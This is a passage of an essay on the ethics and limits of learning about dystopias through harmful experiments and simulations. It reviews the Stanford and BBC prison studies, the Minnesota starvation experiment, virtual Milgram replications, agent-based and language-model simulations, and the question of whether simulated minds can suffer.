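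This reply keeps part of the lesson but changes it. Some of the guards did invent humiliations, and instructions to be tough do not fully explain why. But "people may become cruel when a respected authority asks them to and gives a good reason" is a different finding from "people become cruel when they are made guards", and is closer to what the psychologist Stanley Milgram had already reported from his studies of obedience. If the role of guard is enough to corrupt people, the drafters of a constitution should limit the role itself. If instructions matter, they should also control who may instruct guards, record the instructions, and protect any guard who refuses them.

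Many textbooks kept presenting the study without the criticisms. Zimbardo died in October 2024, and Retraction Watch has since published a guest post on whether journals should retract the study.

### The BBC prison

The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alex Haslam built their prison to test Zimbardo's explanation. As they report in *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (2006), they divided a group of men at random into guards and prisoners and studied them for eight days. According to the revision site SimpleStudy, they chose 15 men from 332 applicants. An independent ethics committee monitored the study and could stop it at any time. The researchers took no part in running the prison and, apart from forbidding violence, did not tell the guards how to treat the prisoners.

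The researchers did plan some changes to the rules. At first, prisoners could hope to be promoted to guard. On the third day the researchers ended promotions, because they predicted that prisoners would unite once they could no longer improve their position individually. The prisoners then began to unite. The guards never identified with their role and were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners eventually overthrew them.

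The men then set up a commune in which everyone was supposed to be equal. It soon ran into trouble because its supporters could not deal with members who broke the rules. Some of the men proposed a much harsher regime with themselves as guards, and the others became less and less willing to resist. The researchers ended the study before anyone could impose this regime by force.

Reicher and Haslam concluded that people come to accept tyranny when their groups fail and leave them powerless. In a University of St Andrews statement, Reicher says tyranny arises when groups break down and cannot use power effectively. This is the opposite of the usual reading of the Stanford study, that the group itself is the danger. In a University of Exeter statement, Haslam accepts that situations influence people but objects to theories that make abuse seem natural and inevitable.

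The BBC result is a lesson about institutional design as well as behaviour. The commune's supporters had not wanted a tyranny, but they had designed an institution that could not enforce its own rules, and its failure made harsher rule attractive. This finding is more useful to people who draft constitutions than the claim that power corrupts, because they can change how an institution enforces its rules.

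Times Higher Education reports that Zimbardo called the study "scientifically irresponsible" and "made for TV". The men knew they were being filmed for a national audience, and a guard who expects his family to watch may behave better than he otherwise would. This is a serious objection to the finding that the guards were mild, but a weaker one to the later drift towards tyranny, since the same cameras were running when some of the men proposed a harsher regime. The men might also have played up the drama for viewers, though, and a single group of 15 men is not enough to tell how much they did.

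Few of the participants seem to have suffered lasting harm. Four years later the researchers traced about two thirds of them and asked them to rate several statements from 1 to 7. Psychology Rocks, a teaching site, reports an average of 6.9 for being glad to have taken part and 1.3 for still being stressed by it. The men the researchers did not reach may have felt differently.

### Did more harm produce better evidence?

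The two prisons can be compared directly because the researchers asked similar questions and used similar groups. The Stanford prisoners suffered more. Their suffering is good evidence that the treatment was harmful, but it does little to support Zimbardo's explanation of why the guards treated them that way.

The BBC study was at least as informative, mainly because Reicher and Haslam filmed throughout, measured the men's attitudes and stress repeatedly, and made predictions before they changed the rules. None of this required anyone to break down. The limits on harm did prevent some of what they could learn, because they had to stop before they could see whether the proposed tyranny would last. An eight-day study with an ethics committee can't show how a tyranny behaves in its tenth year.

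In all three cases, the designers' expectations affected the lesson. Calhoun's expectations mostly affected how he described the mice and which human comparisons he drew. Zimbardo and his assistants influenced the guards' behaviour itself. Reicher and Haslam already believed that people's identification with groups explains how they use power. They planned rule changes to test this theory, then used it to explain the whole study. Their advantage over Zimbardo was that if the prisoners had not united on the third day, everyone would have known the prediction was wrong.

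### What a computed society could fix

Small numbers and missing comparisons weakened all three studies. If only one in twenty colonies like Universe 25 would collapse, a researcher who built a single colony would still have a 5% chance of seeing it collapse, so one collapse is only weak evidence of how often such colonies fail. If a hundred independent colonies all collapsed, the same 5% threshold would imply that more than 97% of such colonies do. Running that many colonies would have meant keeping up to 220,000 real mice at once, while a computer simulation would need only to be run a hundred times.

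Simulation would also supply the missing controls. Researchers could run the Stanford prison with and without Jaffe's talk to the reluctant guard, keeping everything else the same. They could open a door in Universe 25 on day 315 and see whether the colony recovered. They could also save a complete record, so critics could check what someone told the guards without spending years in an archive. But if the simulated mice or prisoners can suffer, a hundred runs would create a hundred times as many victims as one, and they would be easier to create because extra runs take few resources.

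*The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling* (Gwizdałła and Duś, 2026) describes a simple computer simulation of Universe 25, in which each mouse is represented by a few numbers, such as its age, sex and chance of breeding. There is no reason to think that these mice feel anything. For the colony's growth phase, Gwizdałła and Duś ran each combination of settings 100 times. The results varied widely, and in some runs the population died out early. Only tens of runs out of thousands came within 20 mice of Calhoun's figures for both the whole population and adults. Gwizdałła and Duś conclude that his colony followed one of many possible courses. Several combinations of settings also fitted his figures about equally well, so a good fit did not show which settings were right.

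The model is less useful for explaining why the colony declined, because Gwizdałła and Duś took the causes from Calhoun's account and wrote them into the rules. Above a threshold population, some mothers abandon their litters and some males permanently stop mating. Every mouse also has a number between 0 and 1 that affects its breeding. For a male it is the chance that he becomes a father when the program selects him, and for a female it scales the size of her litter. When the population exceeds the threshold, the program multiplies this number by the threshold divided by the population. With a threshold of 400 and a population of 800, this halves the number for both parents, so a pair that started at 1 would have, on average, a quarter as many pups.

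Under these rules, the simulated colony unsurprisingly stops growing. The model shows that Calhoun's explanation could produce a curve like the one he recorded, but it does not confirm the explanation, because Gwizdałła and Duś assumed it when they wrote the program. They say that other mechanisms could explain the same changes.

### What a computed society would not fix

A larger simulation could have the same weakness in a form harder to notice. Someone has to decide what a simulated guard remembers, how much he wants approval and how he reacts to an insult. If the designers believe power corrupts, they may choose settings that make guards easy to corrupt and report the corruption as a finding. More runs would not reveal the mistake, because each would start from the same assumption. Designers could reduce the risk by publishing their settings and predictions in advance and inviting people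 who disagree with them to build a rival version.

Even a simulation without this bias might have little external validity, which is the degree to which results hold outside the setting that produced them. Calhoun's critics doubted that a result about mice in a closed pen would hold for people in a city, and Baum doubted that a result about students in a small room would hold for people who are crowded every day. A simulated police state raises a similar doubt, since its inhabitants may differ from real people in an important way that nobody has thought to check.

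Making a simulation more detailed does not by itself remove this doubt. The Stanford prison experiment used real people, with all the detail of human psychology, and it still misled people about ordinary prisons. Researchers would have to test a simulation against societies they did not use to build it. For example, they could leave one real dictatorship out of their data and check whether the simulation predicts how it ended. This test would work less well for a kind of tyranny that has never existed.

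### How far three cases can carry the argument

Stanford shows that a study can make its subjects suffer greatly without teaching anything sound. But the three cases don't prove that harmful studies never teach anything reliable. Calhoun's experiment was harmful, yet nobody has shown that his finding that moving the feeders could prevent the behavioral sink was wrong.

The selection is also biased. These studies are famous partly because they were shocking and people have argued about them for decades. A dull study with a sound result would have attracted less attention. Two of them used only men and lasted about a week. None reproduced anything like a whole human society, with families, an economy and a history. Milgram's studies and the Nazi experiments on prisoners at Dachau were also harmful research, but they didn't involve building a society.

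The comparison between the prisons is also weaker than it looks because Reicher and Haslam learned from Zimbardo's mistakes, so their gentler study owes some of its quality to his harsher one. Zimbardo had run the prison himself and his team had coached the guards, and Reicher and Haslam corrected both mistakes. But Zimbardo could have avoided them in 1971, and his critics did not need the prisoners' breakdowns to recognise them, so they don't show that somebody had to run a harmful study first, as a defender of such studies could argue.

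## Which lessons can be had by methods that make no victims?

Scientists who experiment on animals already follow three principles, known as the Three Rs, that could apply to simulated dystopias. Replacement means using a method without animals where one exists. Reduction means getting comparable information from fewer animals, and refinement means causing those animals less pain and distress. Bostrom suggests that similar principles could guide research on digital minds, but he warns against copying the rules unchanged, because digital minds may differ from animals in important ways.

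Under a replacement rule, the drafters of the constitution could not propose a harmful simulation until they had shown that no victimless method would teach them the same thing. A victimless method gets a negative result without creating a new unwilling sufferer. Researchers may therefore study suffering that has already happened, and informed volunteers may accept hardship. The drafters could try several such methods on the total mutual surveillance clause, which lets any resident search any other resident's recordings.

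### History and survivors

In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea, and people who had shared a language and a government for centuries came under opposite institutions. Social scientists call this a natural experiment, because it put similar people in different conditions without any researcher arranging it. The division of Germany after the Second World War was another. Both lasted for decades and involved entire societies, with families, economies and secret police, so they provide better evidence for structural lessons than any laboratory could, and studying them does not add to the suffering they caused.

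Natural experiments rarely change one thing at a time. North Korea differs from the South in its ruling party, its planned economy, its trade and its allies, so the comparison alone cannot show which of these made it poorer. The two populations may also differ in other ways, either from the start or because people moved. The northern half of Korea began with most of the country's heavy industry, so its later poverty is harder to blame on a poor start. In Germany, millions of people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, many of them young and skilled, so any later comparison of the two German states is partly a comparison of people who left with people who stayed.

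The East German secret police recruited a great many informers, and citizens have been able to read their own files since the early 1990s. The drafters could learn from those files how people behaved when any colleague might be reporting on them. But only the state could search the files while the regime lasted, whereas the drafters' clause would let everyone search such files, which no country has ever tried.

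Failed communes come closer to Mill's experiments of living, because the adults in them chose to join. Robert Owen founded one at New Harmony, Indiana, in 1825, and it broke up within about two years. Researchers can compare many small communities like this one, and don't have to wait long for the result. But people who join communes are unusual, and they live inside a country that provides courts, customers and somewhere to go if things go wrong. Residents who could not leave might put up with the same rules for much longer.

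People who lived through a dystopia or a failed way of life are the best sources on what it was like. By the end of 1977, Polish researchers had received 106 answers to a questionnaire that asked concentration camp survivors to describe their hunger, including their thoughts, daydreams and conversations. Another 134 people had not replied, and the researchers could not find out how many had refused. The answers also leave out the prisoners who starved to death, and the survivors were recalling events from more than thirty years earlier.

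Doctors imprisoned in the Warsaw ghetto studied and recorded the starvation around them as it happened. *The Warsaw ghetto hunger study* (Fischer, 2022) recounts that the German occupiers confined 450,000 Jews there and set an official allowance of 180 kilocalories a day for Jews, compared with 2,600 for Germans. The doctors did not cause the starvation and could not stop it, so their research created no victims, although it depended on the suffering of an enormous number of people.

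People can seldom measure a famine well while it is happening. In *Experimental Starvation in Man*, Keys, Brozek and colleagues (1945) complained that relief workers' reports lacked information about people's condition before they starved, and left it unclear how much of the damage came from hunger and how much from bad sanitation and the breakdown of medical services. Rescuers rightly cared far more about feeding starving people than about measuring them.

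### Volunteers who agree to go hungry

Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, dealt with this problem by starving volunteers. In 1944 and 1945, his team studied how to help starved civilians in Europe, using 36 conscientious objectors who were doing civilian service instead of fighting. The team told the men about the purpose, hardships and dangers before they volunteered, and chose those who were healthy, emotionally stable and interested in relief work. Each man promised to stay until the end, which a modern ethics committee would not accept because participants must be free to withdraw.

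For the first three months, the men ate a normal diet that averaged 3,150 kilocalories a day. For the next six months, the team cut this to an average of 1,755, mostly from bread, potatoes, cereals, turnips and cabbage, to imitate a European famine. The team wanted each man to lose about a quarter of his weight, quickly at first and then more slowly, and calculated his target for every week with a formula:

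W(t) = F + K × (24 − t)²

Here W(t) is the man's target weight after t weeks of starvation, F is his planned final weight, and K is his total planned loss divided by 576, the square of 24. For a man who was to go from 72 kilograms to 54, K would be 18/576, or 0.03125. His target after 12 weeks would be 54 + 0.03125 × 144, or 58.5 kilograms, so he would lose three quarters of the weight in the first half of the period. If a man strayed from the curve, the team adjusted his bread and potatoes.

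Thirty-four men completed the six months and lost an average of 16.8 kilograms, or 24% of their weight. The average time they could run on a treadmill before exhaustion fell from 245 seconds to 52. They felt cold in July, dreamed about breaking the diet, lost interest in sex and withdrew from one another. They also believed that their minds had slowed down, but intelligence tests showed almost no change. Keys and colleagues concluded that the men could still think as well as before but had lost the will to do so, which neither diaries nor tests alone would have shown.

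An army doctor who had seen the German concentration camps visited the laboratory in July 1945 and judged that the experiment had reproduced the basic clinical pattern of partial starvation, apart from the filth and skin infections. But *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* points out that people in the camps had starved for years, some of them on 400 to 800 kilocalories a day or less. Knowledge of starvation that severe, or of starvation to death, had to come from elsewhere.

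Keys and colleagues acknowledged that they had not reproduced the emotional stresses of a real famine, including those caused by political oppression. According to *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?*, the Minnesota men became irritable and impulsive, and went on spending sprees. In real famines, social norms break down too. The men lived in a supervised building and knew when they would eat properly again, so researchers could learn a good deal from them about behaviour and experience but very little about how a starving society falls apart.

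These lessons came from an experiment that harmed its volunteers. *Might Starvation-Induced Adaptations in Muscle Mass, Muscle Morphology and Muscle Function* reports that the men's depression scores rose sharply but returned to normal once they had regained weight. Their eating took longer to recover. The Minnesota Daily describes interviews with surviving participants, 57 years after the experiment, which found that their weight and eating habits had stayed unsettled for between six months and five years. Eight of 19 had become depressed during the experiment, and six began binge eating afterwards.

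In *They starved so that others be better fed*, Kalm and Semba (2005) report interviews with the 18 men from the Minnesota Starvation Experiment who were still alive in 2003 and 2004. All of them said they would do it again. This is good evidence that they did not see themselves as victims, but it doesn't show how good or bad starvation is, because they approved of taking part in a study that might save lives, not of hunger as a way to live.

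The drafters could study surveillance in a similar way, by recruiting adults to live for a year in a village where every room has cameras and anyone can search the recordings, then asking them how it felt and whether they would stay. But these volunteers would know throughout that they would get their privacy back, just as the Minnesota men knew they would eat normally again. And no ethics committee would let the drafters raise children there to see what happens to people who have never had any privacy.

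### A victim who is not there

Some behavioural lessons are about what people will do to others. In the 1960s Stanley Milgram used deception to study this without giving his volunteers anyone to actually hurt. He asked volunteers at Yale to give a man a stronger electric shock each time the man made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and received no shocks, but the volunteers did not know that. In the best-known version, 65% of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite his protests. Almost all of them showed signs of distress, so the deceived volunteers were themselves victims of the experiment.

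Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, replaced the actor with a life-size virtual woman in a room with images projected on its walls. All 34 participants knew that she was a computer character and they could leave at any time. Twenty-three could see and hear her throughout, as she complained more and more strongly, demanded to stop, and finally slumped forward, unresponsive. The other 11 saw her only briefly at the start, then received her answers as text, without any protests. The script called for 20 shocks.

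All 11 people in the text group gave every shock, compared with 17 of the 23 who could see her. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one in the text group. When she failed to answer a question near the end, the text group waited a median of 7 seconds before going on. Those who could see her waited 23 seconds, and eight of them read the question out again, as though she might not have heard. Their average heart rate rose from 70 beats per minute before the test to 78 by the end, and many said afterwards that their own reactions had surprised them.

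The experiment's groups differed both in whether they could see the woman and in whether she protested, so the results do not show which of these mattered. Slater and colleagues also excluded someone who stopped after only five shocks. Including that person would raise the share of the visible group who stopped early from 26% to 29%. Even so, a larger share of this group went to the end than in Milgram's best-known version, perhaps because they knew nobody was getting hurt. Some said they could continue only by reminding themselves of this.

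A follow-up used a virtual male student as the Learner. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication of the Milgram obedience study*, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) tested 40 male students, six of whom withdrew. Before the test, they asked half of the students to list good things about science and the other half to list good things about being a student. They also asked 20 other men to read out the same words with no Learner in the room.

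Participants who had to give shocks emphasised the correct answers more than the men in the control group, apparently to help the Learner avoid a shock. The students who had been thinking about science seemed to help more and hesitated longer before the last shocks, but they reported less stress. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues concluded that Milgram was wrong to think that obedient people lose sight of their victim. The evidence is weaker because the comparison was not fully randomised. The team recruited the control group later, and its members were about five years older on average.

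Reicher and Haslam, who ran the BBC prison study, were on this team. In the University of St Andrews' *New study changes the way we understand the psychology of obedience*, Reicher says people can harm others despite caring about them because they think a "worthier cause" justifies it. The drafters should apply this to themselves, since they would be harming simulated citizens for the sake of real ones.

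Virtual victims are well suited to lessons about how guards, informers and bystanders behave. For example, the drafters could give participants a virtual neighbour and see when participants report her. They would not learn how a real neighbour would respond, because the virtual one follows a script. Virtual reality can, however, briefly put a real person in the victim's place. *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality* (2020), a study of 60 men, reports that experiencing virtual harassment from the victim's position made men conform less when they later took a version of Milgram's test.

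The method also has an ethical limit. Slater and colleagues point out that if participants could no longer tell virtual reality from the real thing, they might again believe they were hurting someone, and Milgram's ethical problem would return.

### Bad outcomes without minds

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a society can go wrong in a model with no people in it. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) places 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line. Each symbol counts as content if at least four of its eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, are of its own kind. At the start, 26 of the 70 are discontented. Taking turns from left to right, each discontented symbol moves to the nearest place where half its neighbours will be like it, and is inserted between two others.

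Each move changes the neighbourhood the symbol leaves and the one it joins, so some symbols that were content become discontented and move in the next round. After two rounds every symbol is content, but the line consists of six solid blocks. On average, 81.5% of a symbol's neighbours are of its own kind, and 30 of the 70 symbols have no neighbour of the other kind. Alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied every symbol. The symbols ended up divided because each moved regardless of its effect on the others.

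Schelling got similar results on a board of 13 by 16 squares with 138 symbols. At the start, 53% of the zeros' neighbours were zeros and 46% of the stars' neighbours were stars. After the symbols had moved, the figures were about 83% and 80%. He told readers they could repeat the experiment in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper.

A model this simple also lets researchers test changes. Schelling considered a small minority whose members could not move far, and let them settle for three similar neighbours out of eight if they could not reach a place with four. They formed smaller, more numerous clusters, and all of them still got the neighbourhoods they had wanted.

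*Tipping and Residential Segregation* (Zhang, 2011) describes a version of the model in which every agent prefers a mixed neighbourhood, yet complete segregation prevails almost all of the time. Mixed areas sometimes tip into segregation, but segregated areas are much less likely to tip back. Interviews could easily miss this structural lesson, because residents could truthfully say they wanted to live together and give no sign that segregation was likely.

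Schelling's model shows one way a city could become segregated, but not why any real city is. Schelling left out organised discrimination and differences in wealth, and said that the mechanism he studied might rank only third, behind them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the model "extremely beautiful" in *The Schelling Model*, a page he began in 2012 in his online notebooks, but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. The computer model of Calhoun's colony likewise shows only that a cause could have produced the outcome.

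Joshua Epstein's 2002 model of civil violence is closer to what the drafters want to know. Each citizen has a grievance, which equals hardship multiplied by one minus the government's legitimacy. *Understanding the Dynamics of Violent Political Revolutions in an Agent-Based Framework* uses the same formula. If hardship is 0.8 and legitimacy is 0.3, the grievance is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The citizen then estimates the risk of arrest from the number of police and rebels nearby, and multiplies it by a number for his aversion to risk. He rebels if his grievance exceeds the result by more than 0.1.

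Suppose this citizen's dislike of risk is 0.8 and he can see one police officer. If he would be the only rebel, Epstein's formula gives a 90% chance of arrest. The risk term is then 0.72, which is more than his grievance, so he stays quiet. If he would be one of five rebels, the chance of arrest falls to about 37% and the risk term to about 0.3. Now he rebels, although his hardship and his opinion of the government haven't changed. So a country in this model can look calm until a few people gather in one place.

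Each citizen in Epstein's model is just a handful of numbers, so the drafters could simulate millions of them without moral worry. They could have these citizens decide whether to attend a meeting that anyone may later watch, to find out when a campaign against surveillance can start. They would still have to choose numbers for legitimacy and fear, though researchers can sometimes check such choices against real data. *An agent-based model of urban insurgence* builds on a version of Epstein's model that other researchers compared with crime data from 5,660 American cities. But a model that fits crime data may still be wrong about revolutions, and it cannot show what living in fear is like.

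### Populations of language models

Unlike Schelling's symbols, agents built on language models can answer a questionnaire or argue about a law. Researchers have begun to use these agents in place of human subjects, and have tested how closely their answers match those of real people.

In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built what they call digital twins, which are far simpler than the copied people Karnofsky imagined. Each twin is a language model prompted with a real person's answers to 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and preferences. The researchers ran 19 studies on both the twins and the people they represented, and compared their answers on 164 outcomes.

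They measured accuracy by dividing the gap between two answers by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from one. If a person answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 4, the accuracy is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. The twins averaged 0.75, only 0.12 more than random answers, which scored 0.63. Agents that had only 14 demographic facts about each person did about as well as the full twins.

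The researchers also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The average correlation was about 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Squaring it gives 0.04, so a twin's answer typically accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Here, twins given detailed information did better than twins given only demographic facts. The twins did capture something about the people they represented, since the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes.

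The twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of only roughly ten real people would have a similar error. The twins' answers were also too similar to one another on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This is a serious problem for simulating a dystopia, where a few fanatics or unusually brave dissidents may decide what happens.

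The twins were less accurate on political questions than on social ones. They were also worse at representing people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. The drafters would want to know how these people in particular respond when a government starts to fail them.

Other results are mixed. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which twins built from interviews with over 1,000 people predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as those people matched their own earlier answers. Another study reproduced only about half of the experimental effects it tested. The twins in the 2025 study used GPT-4.1, and companies have since released much stronger models, so its figures don't set a limit on what the method can do, but they do show why researchers should compare any new model with real people before relying on it.

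Well-known experiments make poor tests because their results may be in the model's training data. If a simulated guard turns cruel, the model may be repeating textbook accounts of the Stanford prison experiment.

Peng and colleagues recommend language models partly because they can simulate harmful scenarios "without ethical risk". That is true for the human subjects the models replace, but it holds for the simulated agents only if they are not moral patients. The estimates by Chandaria and colleagues showed how much a person's judgment about that depends on which theory of consciousness they accept. Similarly, an animal researcher who replaced mice with another creature that might feel pain would not have satisfied the replacement rule.

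### What the methods can do together

Because the methods have different weaknesses, the drafters could use one to check another. They could use virtual reality to measure how often people inform on a neighbour, put the results into a model like Epstein's, and test the model on East German records not used to build it.

No combination of these methods would show what it is like to grow up under total mutual surveillance, or whether people who grew up under it and then tried privacy would want to return to surveillance. Survivors of other regimes have not lived under it, adult volunteers have already grown up elsewhere, and the artificial populations either have no experiences to report or may themselves be victims. Nobody has published a scale for comparing the methods, so the ratings below are inferences from the evidence.

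| Method | Structural lessons | Behavioural lessons | Experiential lessons | Evaluative lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and testimony | Strong for societies that have existed, but causes are hard to separate | Good, though records are incomplete | Strong, but only from survivors | Good where people have lived under both systems |
| Consenting volunteers | Weak, because studies are small and short | Good for adults under limited hardship | Good, but volunteers know it will end | Partial, because volunteers grew up elsewhere |
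| Virtual victims | Very weak | Good for people who harm, report or stand by | A brief taste of the victim's position | Very weak |
| Simple agent models | Good for showing what could happen, weak for showing what did | Only what the designers put in | None | None |
| Language-model populations | Possible, but largely untested against real societies | Uneven, and weaker on politics | Predicted descriptions, unless the agents have experiences | Predicted opinions, unless the agents have experiences |

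## Can a computer predict a suffering society without containing people who suffer?

The drafters want a program that is accurate enough to forecast a police state but too simple to contain anyone who would suffer under it. In Iain Banks's novel, the right equations are usually enough. Whether they would be enough in reality depends partly on mathematics and partly on which computations, if any, are conscious.

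### Forecasts without shortcuts

An astronomer can calculate an eclipse a century ahead without working out where the Moon will be on every day until then. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut. To learn its exact state after a million steps, a computer has to work through every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that irreducible processes exist in nature and that this is why complex systems are hard to understand. If a person's life is irreducible, nobody could predict exactly how she would get through thirty years in a labour camp without computing all thirty years. That computation might be so detailed that it would itself be a person living through those years.

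But people who want a forecast rarely need it to be exact. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied what happens when a forecaster accepts less detail. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible arrangements, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

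Israeli and Goldenfeld blurred a row by replacing each group of neighbouring cells with a single cell. They then looked for a new rule that would predict the blurred row directly. The new rule works if running it on a blurred starting row always gives the same answer as running the detailed rule on the original row and blurring the result.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced every three cells with a single cell, which was a 1 only if all three were 1s. Under Rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row one step earlier, so every solid block of 1s loses a cell at each end at every step, regardless of the cells around it. A much simpler rule can therefore predict the solid blocks without tracking the rest of the pattern.

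Israeli and Goldenfeld managed to blur 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110, the only rule in the family they knew to be irreducible. Rule 110 can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. But the one simple forecast they found for it was trivial: a certain pattern of five cells will never appear after the start. They could not blur the other 16 rules and did not know whether more computing power would have helped.

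Similarly, forecasting the temperature of an office doesn't require following each of its roughly 10^25 air molecules. *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

It may be possible to predict a society's collapse without simulating each person in detail, just as one can predict a room's temperature without tracking each molecule. To find out whether the courts will still work in the eightieth year, the drafters may need to track only a few quantities, such as how many judges the government has dismissed and how many people still dare to attend a meeting. They would need far more detail to predict whether one particular clerk will report her brother. If the regime's survival depends on her choice, a model without that detail cannot predict when the regime will fall, though it might still show how often similar regimes do.

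Nobody has shown that societies can be simplified as neatly as rule 146, and finding out could be harmful. Israeli and Goldenfeld's method runs the detailed rule on every possible starting arrangement of a small stretch of cells. With groups of three, the stretch has nine cells and 512 possible arrangements. Researchers who looked for a simple model of society this way would simulate many societies in detail to learn which details they could leave out, and those simulations might contain people who suffer. They could sometimes find a shortcut by reasoning instead, as anyone can with the shrinking blocks of rule 146, or take one from history.

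### A test that may err in only one direction

Suppose the drafters build a model whose citizens remember, plan and argue, though less richly than real people do. Before they run it, they need to know whether any of these citizens is a person. In *Nonperson Predicates*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a test for this. The test, called a nonperson predicate, would return 0 for a program it confirms is not a person and 1 for every other program.

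The test may return 1 for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return 0 for a person. A false alarm only makes the drafters give up a useful model, while a false clearance creates victims. There would probably be a great many of them, because the citizens of a simulated country would share a basic design and a test that was wrong about one could be wrong about all. Yudkowsky would let researchers use several tests and accept a program if any of them returned 0. This would let them run more harmless programs, but a single faulty test would make the whole set unsafe.

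A test that flags every program as a possible person would never miss one, but drafters who relied on it could never run anything. Arbital explains why a more useful test would be hard to build. People disagree deeply about which programs are conscious. Researchers also can't approve a broad type of program, such as gravity simulations, all at once, because an enormous system of orbiting bodies could in principle work as a computer that runs a person.

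A capable AI would make the task even harder. If its designers forbid the obvious ways of modelling humans, the AI may turn to the next most effective way, which is especially likely to create a person in a way they did not foresee. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no useful test for whether a model contains a person.

The drafters would need a test for whether a program can suffer before they could safely ask an advanced AI to devise one. When a reader suggested asking an AI, Yudkowsky replied that it would first have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. An obvious way to study whether a type of program can suffer is to run a few examples, which might themselves suffer. Even a request to predict what philosophers would conclude after a thousand years of thought could lead the AI to simulate the philosophers. Arbital's alternative is to design a system that does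 not model minds in detail at all, but the drafters would then have to give up any question it could not answer.

### Odds instead of people

Suppose the drafters want to know how many of the 1,000 clerks in a ministry will inform on a colleague. They could simulate 1,000 clerks with different characters and count the informers, or work with probabilities alone. If each clerk has a 30% chance of informing and decides independently, about 300 will inform, usually between 270 and 330. This calculation doesn't simulate a frightened clerk, so running it harms nobody.

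The drafters still need a way to estimate the 30%. If it depends only on pay and on how many others have informed, a short formula may be enough. If it also depends on what a clerk remembers, whom he loves and how he answers a threat, the model has to track how all of these affect one another. It then carries out much of the clerk's thinking, with probabilities in place of definite thoughts.

Yudkowsky considered the claim that such abstractions would keep a model from being conscious. He replied that this "would be very convenient if it were true" and asked how anyone could know it. The parts of a model that its programmers call abstract are still part of the computation, and the whole system may be sentient. If it is, the drafters could not easily say how many people they had made. There might be one blurred clerk, or a separate clerk for every possibility the model represents.

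### From a torture chamber to a disk

Engineers can also save work by storing results and reading them back. A post on the forum LessWrong, *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, shows how hard it is to say what this does to a victim. It describes five things that someone might do to a man called John Smith:

- Torturers scan his brain, torture him, and then restore his mind and body so that no trace remains.
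- They leave him alone but run a detailed simulation of his brain being tortured for ten seconds.
- They save every step of that simulation on a disk, and later load the steps into memory one after another.
- They do the same with encrypted steps, after losing the key.
- They encrypt the steps with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data itself.

The writer is confident that torturing the man is wrong and sees no moral difference between a biological brain and a simulated one. But loading data encrypted with a one-time pad amounts to writing random bytes to memory, which surely harms nobody. The harm must disappear at some step, yet each step seems to be only a small technical change.

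Where it disappears depends on what makes a process conscious. Many people who replied to the post thought that experience arises when a computer works out each state from the previous one. On this view, the simulation harms John Smith's copy, and copying the results afterwards adds no further harm. Someone might instead hold that a system has the experience whenever it passes through the right states in the right order, however it gets there. Loading the disk would then torture the copy again each time.

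A third answer comes from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how the parts of a physical system affect one another. *Consciousness* (2014) argues from this theory that even a simulation of every relevant cell in a human brain would not be conscious, because the computer running it would probably break down into many small, barely integrated units. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that the computer would not be conscious whatever software it ran, but that an artificial brain with a physical causal structure like ours would be.

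| What the torturers do | If experience comes from working out the states | If passing through the states is enough | If experience depends on the hardware's causal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture him and erase the traces | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Simulate the torture | Harm | Harm | No harm on an ordinary computer |
| Load the stored states | No new harm | Harm at every playback | No harm |
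| Load encrypted states with the key lost | No new harm | Harm, if the format does not matter | No harm |
| Load states encrypted with a one-time pad | No new harm | Hard to say, because some key would turn the same bytes into a happy brain | No harm |

The view that passing through the right states is enough for experience has the strangest consequences. Bytes encrypted with a one-time pad can be decrypted into a brain in agony or a brain in bliss, depending on the key. Similarly, a code could match a waterfall's movements to the states of any brain, so on this view every waterfall would contain every possible experience.

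The view that experience comes from calculating the states avoids this but has trouble with mixed cases. One commenter imagines a computer that chooses at random, at every step, whether to calculate the next state or read it from the disk. The states are the same either way, and no observer can tell which method the computer used. Another commenter points out that, even if the states are the same, changing what the torturer does would change what happens to the victim in a real or simulated torture but not in a playback.

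Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine the same test in a living brain in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*. Researchers record every electrical signal in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then force each of her neurons to repeat its recorded signals. She presses the button again because the neurons that control her hand fire as before, but her neurons no longer influence one another. The researchers could then block the connections between her neurons, which now do nothing, or even cut out part of her brain and replay the signals in that part too. If she still sees green during the first replay, it is hard to explain why either change should stop her from seeing it.

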